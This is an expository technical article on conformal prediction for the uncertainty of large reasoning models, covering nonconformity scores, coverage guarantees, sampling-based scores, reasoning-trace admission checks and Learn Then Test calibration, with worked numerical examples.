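# Conformal Prediction for the Uncertainty of Large Reasoning Models, and Whether It Can Be Manipulated

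## How a conformal prediction set works, and what a reasoning model adds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's rough confidence signal into a set of candidate outputs. The set contains a correct output with a probability the user chooses in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method in the late 1990s, and it works with any model whose outputs can be scored. Since 2023 researchers have applied it to language models, and more recently to large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning (the reasoning trace) before the final answer. Users read the size of the set as a measure of uncertainty, with more candidates indicating more doubt. If people use the set's size to decide which answers to trust, it matters what the guarantee covers and whether someone could distort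 the size without changing the answers.

Suppose a reasoning model is asked whether 360 has 12, 18, 24 or 30 positive divisors, and it answers 24. This is correct, because 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, and a divisor has four possible powers of 2, three of 3 and two of 5. A user who wants to know how far to rely on the answer can ask the model for its confidence, and it might write "95%". The user can also run the question 100 times. If 62 runs give 24, 21 give 18, 12 give 30 and 5 give 12, the agreement rate is 62%. A third option is to build a prediction set, perhaps {18, 24}, using a procedure that, over many such questions, produces sets containing the right answer at least 90% of the time.

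Neither the 95% nor the 62% has this property. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites work in which reinforcement learning made the mismatch between confidence and accuracy worse. Retraining only partly corrects it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the stated confidence of the runs that agree with the majority and measures the typical gap between that average and actual accuracy. On questions unlike the training data, a fine-tuning method cut the gap from 30.53 to 18.19 points, which is still a large error for anyone who takes the stated confidence literally.

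Agreement between runs can also mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. When the model gave the same answer to a question in at least 80% of runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. For reasoning models, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that agreement is a weaker signal than stated confidence when there are few samples. On a mathematics benchmark, agreement over two runs scored 65.9, while a single stated confidence scored 78.8. Conformal prediction can use any of these signals, but their ranking depends on the model and the number of samples.

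### From a score to a set

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) presents it as a short recipe. It begins with a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when candidate answer y is a poor fit with the model's predictions for question x. For a classifier, the standard score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to y. For the divisor question, the score can instead be one minus the share of the 100 runs that gave y, which requires only the model's answers. The four options then score 0.38 (for 24), 0.79 (for 18), 0.88 (for 30) and 0.95 (for 12).

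The user then takes a calibration set of n questions with known answers, none of which were used to train the model or design the score, and computes the score of the correct answer to each. This score is low if the model favoured the correct answer and high if it favoured a different one.

The user then picks an error level α, the failure rate they will accept, and sorts the n calibration scores. The threshold is the score at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the prediction set contains every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

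Here are 19 calibration scores, invented for illustration and already sorted: 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.81, 0.93. With α = 0.10 the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.81. The options 24 and 18 fall below it, 30 and 12 lie above it, and the prediction set is {18, 24}. A user with a different tolerance for error reads a different rank off the same list:

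| Error level α | Rank k | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.61 | {24} |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.81 | {18, 24} |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.93 | {18, 24, 30} |
| 0.01 | 20 | none available | {12, 18, 24, 30} |

In the last row, the calibration set is too small for the requested coverage. The threshold should be the 20th score, but there are only 19, so the method treats it as infinite and returns every candidate answer. At α = 0.10, the user needs at least nine calibration questions to get an informative set.

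The model's answer to the question is 24 in every row, and only the set changes.

### Why the correct answer lands in the set

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if shuffling its order leaves the joint distribution unchanged (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2026). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are questions drawn at random, without replacement, from a fixed bank, even though those draws are not independent.

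Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the correct answer to the new question. Sₙ₊₁ exists, but the user cannot compute it because the correct answer is unknown. Suppose first that no two scores tie. If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, and the score function was fixed beforehand, then the n+1 scores are also exchangeable. Every ordering of the scores is then equally likely, so the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among them is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n+1.

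The correct answer enters the set exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which is the same as saying that its rank among all n+1 scores is at most k. The probability of a rank of at most k is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up,

1 − α ≤ P(correct answer in the set) = k/(n+1) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

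In the example, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Ties can only raise coverage (the share of questions whose prediction set contains a correct answer), so the lower bound still holds. The upper bound loosens by the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score, which is a realistic possibility when the score is a count over a few runs.

The "+1" in the rank formula counts the new question in the ranking. With 20 calibration scores, the plain 90th percentile is the 18th smallest, which gives coverage of only 18/21, about 86%. The corrected rank is 19.

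The proof does not assume that the model is accurate, but it does assume that the score does not depend on the calibration data. A team breaks this assumption if it tries two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the lower error and then calibrates on the same questions. Angelopoulos and Barber's textbook uses almost exactly this case as an exercise in how the guarantee fails. Choosing prompts or sampling settings this way causes the same problem, because they are part of the score in the proof.

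Exchangeability fails more visibly when the calibration and test questions come from different subjects. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to LLaMA-13B, a language model without long reasoning traces, on four-option exam questions in 16 subjects. They split each subject at random into calibration and test halves and repeated the split 100 times. When both halves came from the same subject, average coverage stayed close to the 90% target. When they calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, it dropped to around 83%. Coverage changed less between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

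Another concern about exchangeability is that language is sequential. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo of 106 studies up to early 2026, describes the assumption as a mathematical approximation for this reason. The concern matters when a method calibrates individual words or steps. It matters much less when the unit is a whole question, because the proof requires only that the questions be exchangeable with one another. The words within each trace can depend on one another in any way.

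### Valid sets that are useless

The proof works for any score, even pure random noise, which is Angelopoulos and Bates's example. On four-option questions with α = 0.10, each option, right or wrong, would then have about a 90% chance of entering the set, and the average set would hold 3.6 of the four options. Coverage would meet its 90% target, but the user would learn nothing about which option is right.

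A good score ranks correct answers well below incorrect ones, so a threshold high enough to admit 90% of the correct answers still excludes most of the incorrect ones. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, harder subjects had larger sets. Formal logic and college chemistry had the largest on average, and marketing had some of the smallest. The model's top answer was also right more often when the set was small, which makes set size useful for deciding which answers to send to a human. But the theorem does not limit set size. The upper bound above limits only how far coverage can exceed the target, and a weak model can need enormous sets to hit the target exactly.

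Coverage and set size should therefore be reported separately. A system can meet its coverage target even when its score has become worthless, and a user who looks only at coverage would not notice.

### What the 90% averages over

The proof establishes marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all questions. It does not guarantee that the set {18, 24} has a 90% chance of containing the number of divisors of 360, or that each kind of question gets 90% coverage. Suppose that four fifths of the questions are algebra, with 95% coverage, and one fifth are geometry, with 70%. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but the error rate on geometry questions is 30%, three times the advertised 10%.

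Subgroup coverage is the stronger requirement that the rate hold within each named group. The choice of score affects how much coverage varies between groups. Using one minus the model's probability gives the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it tends to undercover hard groups and overcover easy ones. If the groups are few and known in advance, setting a separate threshold for each restores the guarantee, but each group then needs its own calibration set. This approach does not extend to individual questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the features of a question vary continuously, no procedure can guarantee coverage for every value of those features without producing uninformative sets.

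Marginal coverage also averages over calibration sets. The probability of 18/20 in the worked example covers the whole experiment of drawing 19 calibration questions, computing a threshold, and drawing a new question. But a team that deploys a system draws one calibration set and keeps the resulting threshold. If the questions are independent draws and the scores do not tie, about 42% of possible 19-question calibration sets produce a threshold whose long-run coverage is below 90%. Other sets produce higher coverage, which brings the average up to 90%. The spread narrows as the calibration set grows.

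A high-probability guarantee concerns the particular calibration set the user has. The user picks a second tolerance δ and requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold has a long-run error rate of at most α. Split conformal prediction can meet this requirement if the user runs it at an error level stricter than α and the data are independent draws; exchangeability alone is not enough. This guarantee also takes more data. With 19 scores, even using the largest as the threshold leaves a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that coverage falls below 90%. Bringing that chance under 5% takes at least 29 calibration questions. A careful buyer would want a system's documentation to specify which of these guarantees "90% coverage" refers to.

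### What a reasoning model changes

So far the reasoning trace has played no role: the user threw away 100 traces and counted 100 answers. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, treat the output as a pair, a trace r followed by an answer y. The model generates the trace first and the answer conditional on it, so the probability of the pair is p(r | x) × p(y | r, x). The probability of the answer alone is the sum of that product over every trace the model could have written:

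p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | r, x), summed over all traces r.

Nobody can compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible traces of just 1,000 tokens. The agreement rate estimates the sum by sampling. The model's token probabilities at the end of one run instead give p(y | r, x) for that run's trace alone. If the trace ends with the conclusion that there are 18 divisors, the model will put nearly all the probability on 18, even if other runs would have ended with different answers. Scores for reasoning models can differ a good deal depending on which of these quantities they use.

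The last step of the recipe also fails when the space is this large. The user can score every candidate when there are four options, but with free-form traces can score only the outputs the model has produced. If none of the sampled outputs is correct, no threshold will put a correct one in the set. Any guarantee over sampled candidates has to account for that failure, for instance by counting it as an error or allowing abstention.

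A correct answer can also follow from bad reasoning. A model might find that 360 has three distinct prime factors, compute (3+1)! and report 24. Li and colleagues note that existing conformal methods either calibrate the answer and ignore the trace, or treat the whole text as one unit and never check whether the trace supports the answer. Both kinds of method would count the factorial argument as a success. Excluding it requires an admission check, a rule or verifier that decides whether a trace counts as valid. Li and colleagues add one and calibrate with a procedure called Learn Then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee.

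How much this matters in practice depends on what counts as bad reasoning, and the published rates differ widely. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models correctly answered 117 of 146 olympiad-style problems, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those correct answers. On one subset of 31 problems, the models answered 13 correctly, none with sound reasoning.

More recent measurements that separate errors by consequence are less alarming. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined traces from nemotron-3-super on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Traces with correct answers averaged 0.99 flagged defects but only 0.17 fatal ones, while traces with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that combined a correct answer with a reasoning error. Eight errors were in exploratory branches or were repaired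 before the conclusion, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect what the question asked for. In the remaining two traces, the argument for the answer failed. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analyzed the structure of traces and similarly found that most erroneous steps never become premises of the final answer.

The samples are small, and the panel in *Reasoning Jury* consisted of models that can be wrong. Still, the difference between "contains an error" and "fails to support its answer" probably explains much of the gap between these rates, along with the stricter standard of proof in olympiad problems and the older models in the 2025 work. The choice between these criteria matters for conformal prediction because a strict admission check rejects many traces whose conclusions are well supported, so the sets must grow to compensate or the procedure finds no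 valid threshold, while a lax check accepts lucky guesses. Checking the answer against a key does not help, since, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* stresses, when a trace's answer is correct, errors in the trace cannot be detected from the answer.

The last complication is that users may not have access to the token probabilities or the full trace. A user who runs an open model, whose weights are published, can read both. According to Ashby and colleagues, closed models that users reach through a provider's interface may expose only partial information, such as sampled outputs with or without token probabilities. This was the situation in early 2026, and access varies by provider and model, so deployment plans depend on the current terms. Missing token probabilities may matter less than Ashby and colleagues expected. They found that methods without them tended to have lower coverage error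 and smaller sets, although the comparison spans different models, tasks and error levels and so cannot isolate the effect of the score. These methods need more computation, however. At 100 runs per question, even the 19-question calibration set in the example requires 1,900 runs. A withheld trace is harder to work around. If the provider returns a summary, an admission check can assess only the summary, and if it returns the answer alone, the user can calibrate only the answer.

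## Building a prediction set over final answers

Coverage holds for any nonconformity score, but the choice of score determines how large the sets are, which questions they fail on and how many model runs they require. The available scores depend on whether the question comes with a fixed list of answers and whether the model exposes its token probabilities. Open-ended questions are also harder because the model may never produce the right answer.

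### Fixed options: LAC and APS

For multiple-choice questions, the standard score is one minus the option's probability, called LAC after "least ambiguous set-valued classifier". In their LLaMA-13B experiment, Kumar and colleagues took the model's raw outputs for the letters A to D, rescaled them to sum to one and averaged the results over ten prompts, each with a different worked example. The average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was already small, ranging from 1% in high-school biology to 7% in marketing.

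A reasoning model's answer probabilities at the end of one trace mostly reflect that trace's conclusion. Averaging them over several traces gives a better estimate of the model's overall uncertainty, but each additional trace requires another run.

LAC looks at each option's probability in isolation. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead rank the options from most to least likely and add up their probabilities. An option's score is the total probability of the options above it, plus a random fraction u of its own:

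LAC: s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

APS scores each option y as s(x, y) = (sum of p(y′ | x) over options y′ ranked above y) + u × p(y | x), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model gives the four options of the divisor question the probabilities below. The LAC threshold at α = 0.10 is 0.81, as before. APS has its own calibration scores, so it has its own threshold. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the APS scores of correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a large calibration set gives a threshold close to 0.90.

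| Option | Probability | LAC score | In the LAC set | APS score | In the APS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.38 | yes | 0 to 0.62 | always |
| 18 | 0.21 | 0.79 | yes | 0.62 to 0.83 | always |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.88 | no | 0.83 to 0.95 | 58% of draws |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.95 | no | 0.95 to 1.00 | never |

LAC returns {18, 24}. APS returns the same two options and often adds a third, 30, so its sets average 2.58 options. If the probabilities are accurate, these larger sets contain the right answer 90% of the time on questions like this one, compared with 83% for LAC. LAC therefore needs coverage above 90% on other questions to average 90% overall.

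LAC and APS differ more on harder questions. At α = 0.20, the LAC threshold falls to 0.61, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.39 to be included. For a question whose options have probabilities 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, LAC returns an empty set, while APS, with a threshold near 0.80, returns at least three of the four options. APS can also produce empty sets when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option and the random draw is high. Users can prevent empty sets by always keeping the top option, which can only raise coverage.

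APS includes extra options to keep coverage steadier from question to question, but this works only if the probabilities are accurate. Ashby and colleagues describe a variant, regularised APS, that penalises options far down the ranking, where probabilities are tiny and unstable. The penalty has little effect with four options but matters more with hundreds. Set sizes over fixed options are already used in practice, for example by CP-Router to decide when a question needs a reasoning model.

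### Counting answers instead of reading probabilities

Many providers do not expose token probabilities. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) proposed an early conformal method for this situation, using the share of sampled responses that give each answer. They calculate that estimating an answer's probability this way to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 9,604 samples per question. But a conformal method uses only the ranking of the scores, so they use a rough count over about 30 samples.

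Suppose the user drops the four options, asks the model how many divisors 360 has, and samples 20 answers:

| Answer | Count | Frequency | Score (1 − frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If calibration with 20 samples per question gives a threshold of 0.85, the set is {18, 24}. If it gives 0.90, the set is {12, 18, 24, 30}. No threshold produces a set of three, because 30 and 12 tie. Ties also occur between questions. An answer that appears twice gets a score of 0.90 whether the other 18 samples agree or scatter over 18 different answers, although these cases reflect very different levels of doubt.

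Su and colleagues add two terms to separate such cases. The first is normalised entropy, a measure of how scattered the answers are: 0 if all samples agree and 1 if all differ. It is 0.42 in the example. Every answer to a question receives the same entropy, so this term breaks ties between questions only. The second term measures how similar an answer's meaning is to that of the most frequent answer, which breaks ties within a question. The full score is

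s = −frequency + λ₁ × entropy − λ₂ × similarity,

with the weights λ₁ and λ₂ chosen on separate validation questions. The similarity term suits trivia, where a near-synonym of the leading answer is probably a good candidate. It has less to offer in arithmetic, since nothing about the text "30" makes it a better guess than "12".

Su and colleagues compared this score with a standard one based on token probabilities, using Llama-2-13B, which is not a reasoning model. On TriviaQA, at an error level of 0.25, sets averaged 1.43 answers with the sampled score and 1.59 with token probabilities. On WebQuestions, which contains questions that people typed into a search engine, the sampled score gave smaller sets at an error level of 0.45 (1.60 against 2.02) but larger ones at 0.35 (5.33 against 4.61). These error levels are high for most applications. On TriviaQA at 0.45, sets averaged only 0.66 answers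 with the sampled score, so at least a third of them were empty.

When the correct answer to a calibration question never appears among the samples, that question's score is infinite. The threshold stays finite only if there are few such questions. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, so two infinite scores are enough to make it infinite. The prediction set then contains every possible answer, which is too many to list.

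### Sampling until a calibrated rule says stop

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates the sampling process itself. The model produces one answer at a time, and the procedure adds each answer to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it closely resembles one already there. After each addition, the procedure computes a confidence score for the whole set. Sampling stops when that score passes a cut-off or the sampling budget runs out, which was 20 samples in the paper's experiments.

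To choose the three cut-offs, for quality, similarity and stopping, the user tries a grid of settings on the calibration questions and counts each setting's failures, meaning questions where the set contains no acceptable answer. A setting passes if a true failure rate above α would rarely produce so few failures. With 100 calibration questions and α = 0.10, a true failure rate of 10% would produce four or fewer failures about 2.4% of the time, and five or fewer about 5.8% of the time. A single setting tested at the 5% level therefore passes only if it has at most four failures. Testing many settings requires a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the test stricter. Among the settings that pass, the procedure picks the one that best balances small sets and few wasted samples.

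This method applies Learn Then Test, so its guarantee holds with high probability. The guarantee covers whether the set contains at least one acceptable answer, but not whether the other answers are acceptable. The user defines "acceptable" and could require a valid reasoning trace as well as a correct answer.

Quach and colleagues tested the procedure on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, and average failure rates stayed at or below the target. On trivia, rules that used the model's likelihoods produced sets less than half the size, averaged over error levels, of those from a rule that took a fixed number of samples. The likelihood rules need token probabilities, but a user without them can still use the fixed-number rule or try agreement between samples as the confidence signal.

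A stopping rule can't help with a question that the model almost always gets wrong. If each sample independently had a 30% chance of being right, seven samples would bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 10%. With a 2% chance per sample, it would take 114 samples, nearly six times the budget. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller budget narrows the range of error levels their procedure can reach. If no setting passes the test, the procedure does not output a set.

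### When the right answer never appears

If none of the samples is correct on 15% of questions, no way of selecting among them can give 90% coverage. According to *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), several conformal methods avoid this problem by assuming that every batch of samples contains an acceptable answer. The assumption can hide a large shortfall, because a user who drops the failed questions from calibration and reaches 90% coverage on the rest covers only 76.5% of all questions (0.85 × 90%).

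*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a fallback label, "everything else", for all the answers the model has not produced. A set that includes this label is correct by definition but tells the user very little, so the aim is to use it as rarely as possible. The method does this by estimating the missing mass, the probability that the next sample would be an answer not yet seen.

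The estimate comes from the classical Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. In the example with 20 samples, only one answer, 20, appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 1/20, or 5%. Noorani and colleagues also derive a formula for how much one more sample is expected to reduce the missing mass. It divides twice the number of answers seen exactly twice by the square of the number of samples. Two answers appeared twice, so the expected reduction is 2 × 2/400, or one percentage point. The method keeps sampling a question while the expected reduction is above a cut-off, which it sets on a separate part of the calibration data so that the average number of samples stays within budget.

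Each sampled answer's score is one minus its estimated probability. The fallback label's score is two minus the missing mass, or 1.95 here, so the label always scores at least as high as any sampled answer. As the threshold rises, the label enters the prediction sets of questions with the most missing mass first.

Noorani and colleagues tested their method on 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, with a 95% target. The fallback label appeared in 16% of sets. They also ran conformal language modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, with the label added to both and the same average number of samples. The label appeared in 70% of sets for conformal language modeling and 61% for SCOPE-Gen. The advantage was smaller on a date-reasoning task with a 70% target, where the rates were 25% for their method, 32% for conformal language modeling and 51% for SCOPE-Gen. The GSM8K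 result varied by about 14 percentage points across random splits of the data. Neither of the models tested was a reasoning model.

The reported coverage of 95% counts every set with the fallback label as a success. The set had no fallback for 84% of questions, and for 79% it had no fallback and contained the right answer. So when the method gave only specific answers, the set included the right one about 94% of the time. The same calculation for conformal language modeling gives 23% out of 30%, or about 77%. For someone who has to act on the answers, coverage among sets without the fallback is more useful than the reported coverage.

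Li, Hu and colleagues instead tell the user in advance which targets cannot be met. They draw a fixed number of samples for every calibration question and count the questions where none is acceptable. They divide that count by n + 1 to get the minimum risk level, below which they do not promise coverage. For targets above this level, they choose the smallest set that keeps the calibration error low enough.

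The paper's stated floor on α is slightly too low because the rule for setting the threshold adds one failure to the count, to allow for the new question. With 19 calibration questions and one failure, the stated floor is 1/20, or 5%, but the rule has no solution unless α is at least 2/20, or 10%. The gap shrinks as the calibration set grows. In the paper's experiments, with about 2,000 calibration questions, it is 0.05 percentage points, which makes no practical difference.

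Those experiments covered six question-answering datasets and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short of the target when the user asked for an error level below the floor, and otherwise met or closely tracked it. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, with diminishing returns. Merging near-duplicate answers made the sets smaller. The floor also depended on the test for an acceptable answer, which by default was a sentence-similarity score of at least 0.7 against the reference answer. This test is risky for numerical answers because a wrong number can look much like the right one, and a lenient test would make the floor seem lower than it is.

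The fallback label is better when the user needs a set for every question at a strict target. The floor gives a clearer guarantee, because coverage then refers only to answers the user can read. But the floor is an average over the whole question bank, so it rules out a strict target even for the easy questions.

### What reasoning models do to the scores

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the stated confidence of four reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, on five question-answering benchmarks. The models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong. Their stated confidence was fairly accurate on older benchmarks, where they got most questions right, but poor on harder ones such as GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated. The models date from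 December 2024 to February 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

Averaged over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on GPQA by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose, but calibration error rose by much more. Mei and colleagues found that on such questions the extra reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. Giving a fresh session of the model the trace and asking it to reassess the confidence improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

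Conformal prediction still works when a model is overconfident. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and 50% of the time when it states 90%. Its stated confidence still ranks the answers correctly, and the threshold adjusts for the overconfidence. The score is less useful when right and wrong answers receive the same value. Models tend to state confidence in round numbers, and if nearly every value is 90%, 95% or 100%, the score sorts most answers into only three levels.

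Repeated sampling may not provide the missing detail, because reasoning models often give the same answer each time. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, compared established methods with plain repeated sampling, using ten samples per question. They tested four reasoning models, including the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna, on three datasets with three measures of calibration, which gave 36 comparisons. Asking the models to state their confidence produced no statistically significant improvement in any of them. Paraphrasing the question significantly improved calibration in three comparisons and significantly worsened it in three others. Biéchy and colleagues attribute these results to reinforcement learning, which they say concentrates a model's output on a few answers. Other changes to the prompts, which the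 team applied only to benign questions, widened the spread of answers and improved calibration on average.

They did not build prediction sets, and calibration differs from ranking. A stated confidence can be too high everywhere and still separate right answers from wrong ones, which is all a conformal score has to do. Their results therefore do not contradict the earlier finding that stated confidence is the stronger signal when the user can draw only two samples, but they do show that the established ways of improving on repeated sampling are unreliable.

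A small invented example shows what low variability does to the sets. A user draws 20 samples for each of 99 calibration questions:

| Pattern in the 20 samples | Questions | Score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80 | 0 |
| Mixed, with the correct answer among them | 7 | between 0 and 1 |
| All the same wrong answer | 12 | infinite |

At α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, but only 87 scores are finite, so no usable threshold exists. At α = 0.20, the threshold is the 80th smallest score, which is 0, so the set includes an answer only if all 20 samples gave it. The 70th smallest score is also 0, so α = 0.30 produces the same sets, and coverage stays at about 80% even though the target is 70%.

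More seriously, at any usable threshold, each of the 92 unanimous questions gets a set with one answer, and 12 of those answers are wrong. The user can't distinguish them from the 80 correct answers by set size, whatever the value of α.

The refinements described above do not help when all samples agree. The entropy is 0 for every such question, and the similarity term does not apply to the leading answer. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is also 0, because no answer appeared exactly once, so the fallback label is least likely to appear on these questions. Adding a tiny random number to each score would break the ties and bring coverage back to the target, but only by discarding answers at random. Drawing more samples helps only if some of them differ.

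### What speaks for each score

LAC suits multiple-choice questions on an open model, provided the user averages the probabilities over several traces. It is simple, and its sets are the smallest on average when the probabilities are accurate. APS is preferable when the hard questions matter most, such as when a human will review them, because LAC's sets tend to include the correct answer too rarely on those questions.

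Frequency requires only the sampled answers, and it works best when they are short enough to compare exactly and differ between runs. In the comparison by Ashby and colleagues, methods without token probabilities did particularly well on open-ended generation. A pilot of a few dozen questions would show how often the samples are unanimous, and therefore whether frequency can distinguish between questions. If most questions produce unanimous samples, stated confidence is worth trying as a tie-breaker, because it can still vary between those questions and adds little computation.

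For open-ended questions, a calibrated stopping rule saves computation when many questions need only one or two samples. The entropy and missing-mass terms are worth adding when answers vary widely. In tests by Li, Hu and colleagues, removing components of their score changed the size of the sets but left coverage broadly stable. A user can therefore choose among scores by comparing average set sizes on questions that are not in the calibration set.

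## Covering the answer and its reasoning together

The methods above mostly calibrate the final answer, so lucky reasoning such as the factorial argument counts as a success. Li, Zhao and Huai's CoRAP (Conformal Reasoning–Answer Prediction), published in April 2026, sets a stricter condition. Its sets contain pairs of a reasoning trace and its final answer, and a set succeeds only if at least one pair has a correct answer and a trace that passes an admission check. CoRAP takes its sampling loop and calibration from conformal language modeling, and adds this definition of success and a stopping rule that also depends on the quality of the answer.

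### The sampling loop

CoRAP needs three quality functions. Q rates a trace and its answer as a pair, F rates the whole set collected so far, and A rates the answer of the best pair in the set. Each function has its own threshold, and the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. If the pair's quality Q is below λ₁, the procedure discards the pair and returns to step 1. Otherwise it adds the pair to the set.
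3. The procedure finds the pair in the set with the highest Q. It stops if the set's quality F is at least λ₂ and the quality A of that pair's answer is at least λ₃.
4. If either condition fails, it returns to step 1, until it has used up the sampling budget.

Here is an invented run on the divisor question, with thresholds of 0.40, 1.20 and 0.80, and with F defined as the sum of the pair qualities:

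| Sample | Argument in the trace | Answer | Q | F | A of the best pair | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factors 360 as 2² × 3² × 5 | 18 | 0.35 | – | – | discard |
| 2 | Three prime factors, so (3+1)! | 24 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 | keep, continue |
| 3 | Exponents 3, 2 and 1, so 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 0.95 | keep, stop |

During calibration, where the answers are known, each set receives a loss of 0 or 1:

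L = 0 if some pair in the set has a correct answer and an admitted trace, and L = 1 otherwise.

The set in the example has a loss of 0 because of sample 3. If λ₂ had been 0.50, the loop would have stopped after sample 2. The set would still count as a success under an answer-only method, but it would count as a failure under CoRAP, provided CoRAP's admission check rejects the factorial argument.

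The two members of the final set give the same answer. CoRAP drops the duplicate check that Quach and colleagues use, so five paraphrases of one argument would count as a set of five. The size of a CoRAP set therefore reflects how long the sampler ran before it met its stopping condition, and using size to measure doubt also requires counting the distinct answers.

The three thresholds also interact. Suppose λ₂ is 0.50 and the user raises λ₁ from 0.40 to 0.60. The loop now discards sample 2 and stops at sample 3, with a sound argument in the set. Here the stricter filter turns a failure into a success, but in other cases it would discard the only good pair. Because a stricter filter can raise or lower the failure rate, the user cannot calibrate the way split conformal prediction does, by moving one threshold along a sorted list of scores.

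### Testing every setting of the thresholds

Learn Then Test avoids this problem by treating each combination of thresholds as a separate claim to test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed it for error rates that do not rise or fall steadily with a threshold. As in conformal language modeling, the user tries a grid of settings, here triples (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃), on all n calibration questions and counts each setting's failures S. The null hypothesis is that the setting's true failure rate exceeds α, and its p-value is

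p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ S).

The p-value is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly α. If the true rate is higher than α, so few failures are even less likely. An unsafe setting therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and the same holds for any other cut-off, so a small p-value is good evidence that the setting is safe.

If 100 unsafe settings each had a 20% chance of passing, about 20 would pass by luck. The user therefore controls the family-wise error rate ε, the probability that at least one unsafe setting passes. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, under which a setting passes only if its p-value is at most ε divided by the number of settings.

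Li, Zhao and Huai used 1,500 calibration examples and a default ε of 0.2, and their lowest error level was α = 0.3. Suppose the grid has 100 settings. A setting then passes only if its p-value is at most 0.2/100 = 0.002. At a true failure rate of 30%, the expected number of failures is 450, with a standard deviation of about 18. A count low enough to pass lies almost three standard deviations below that, at 398 failures or 26.5%. The limits below follow from the binomial formula with α = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, and are not figures from the paper:

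| Calibration examples | Settings in the grid | Most failures allowed | As a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 434 | 28.9% |
| 1,500 | 100 | 398 | 26.5% |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 387 | 25.8% |
| 300 | 100 | 67 | 22.3% |

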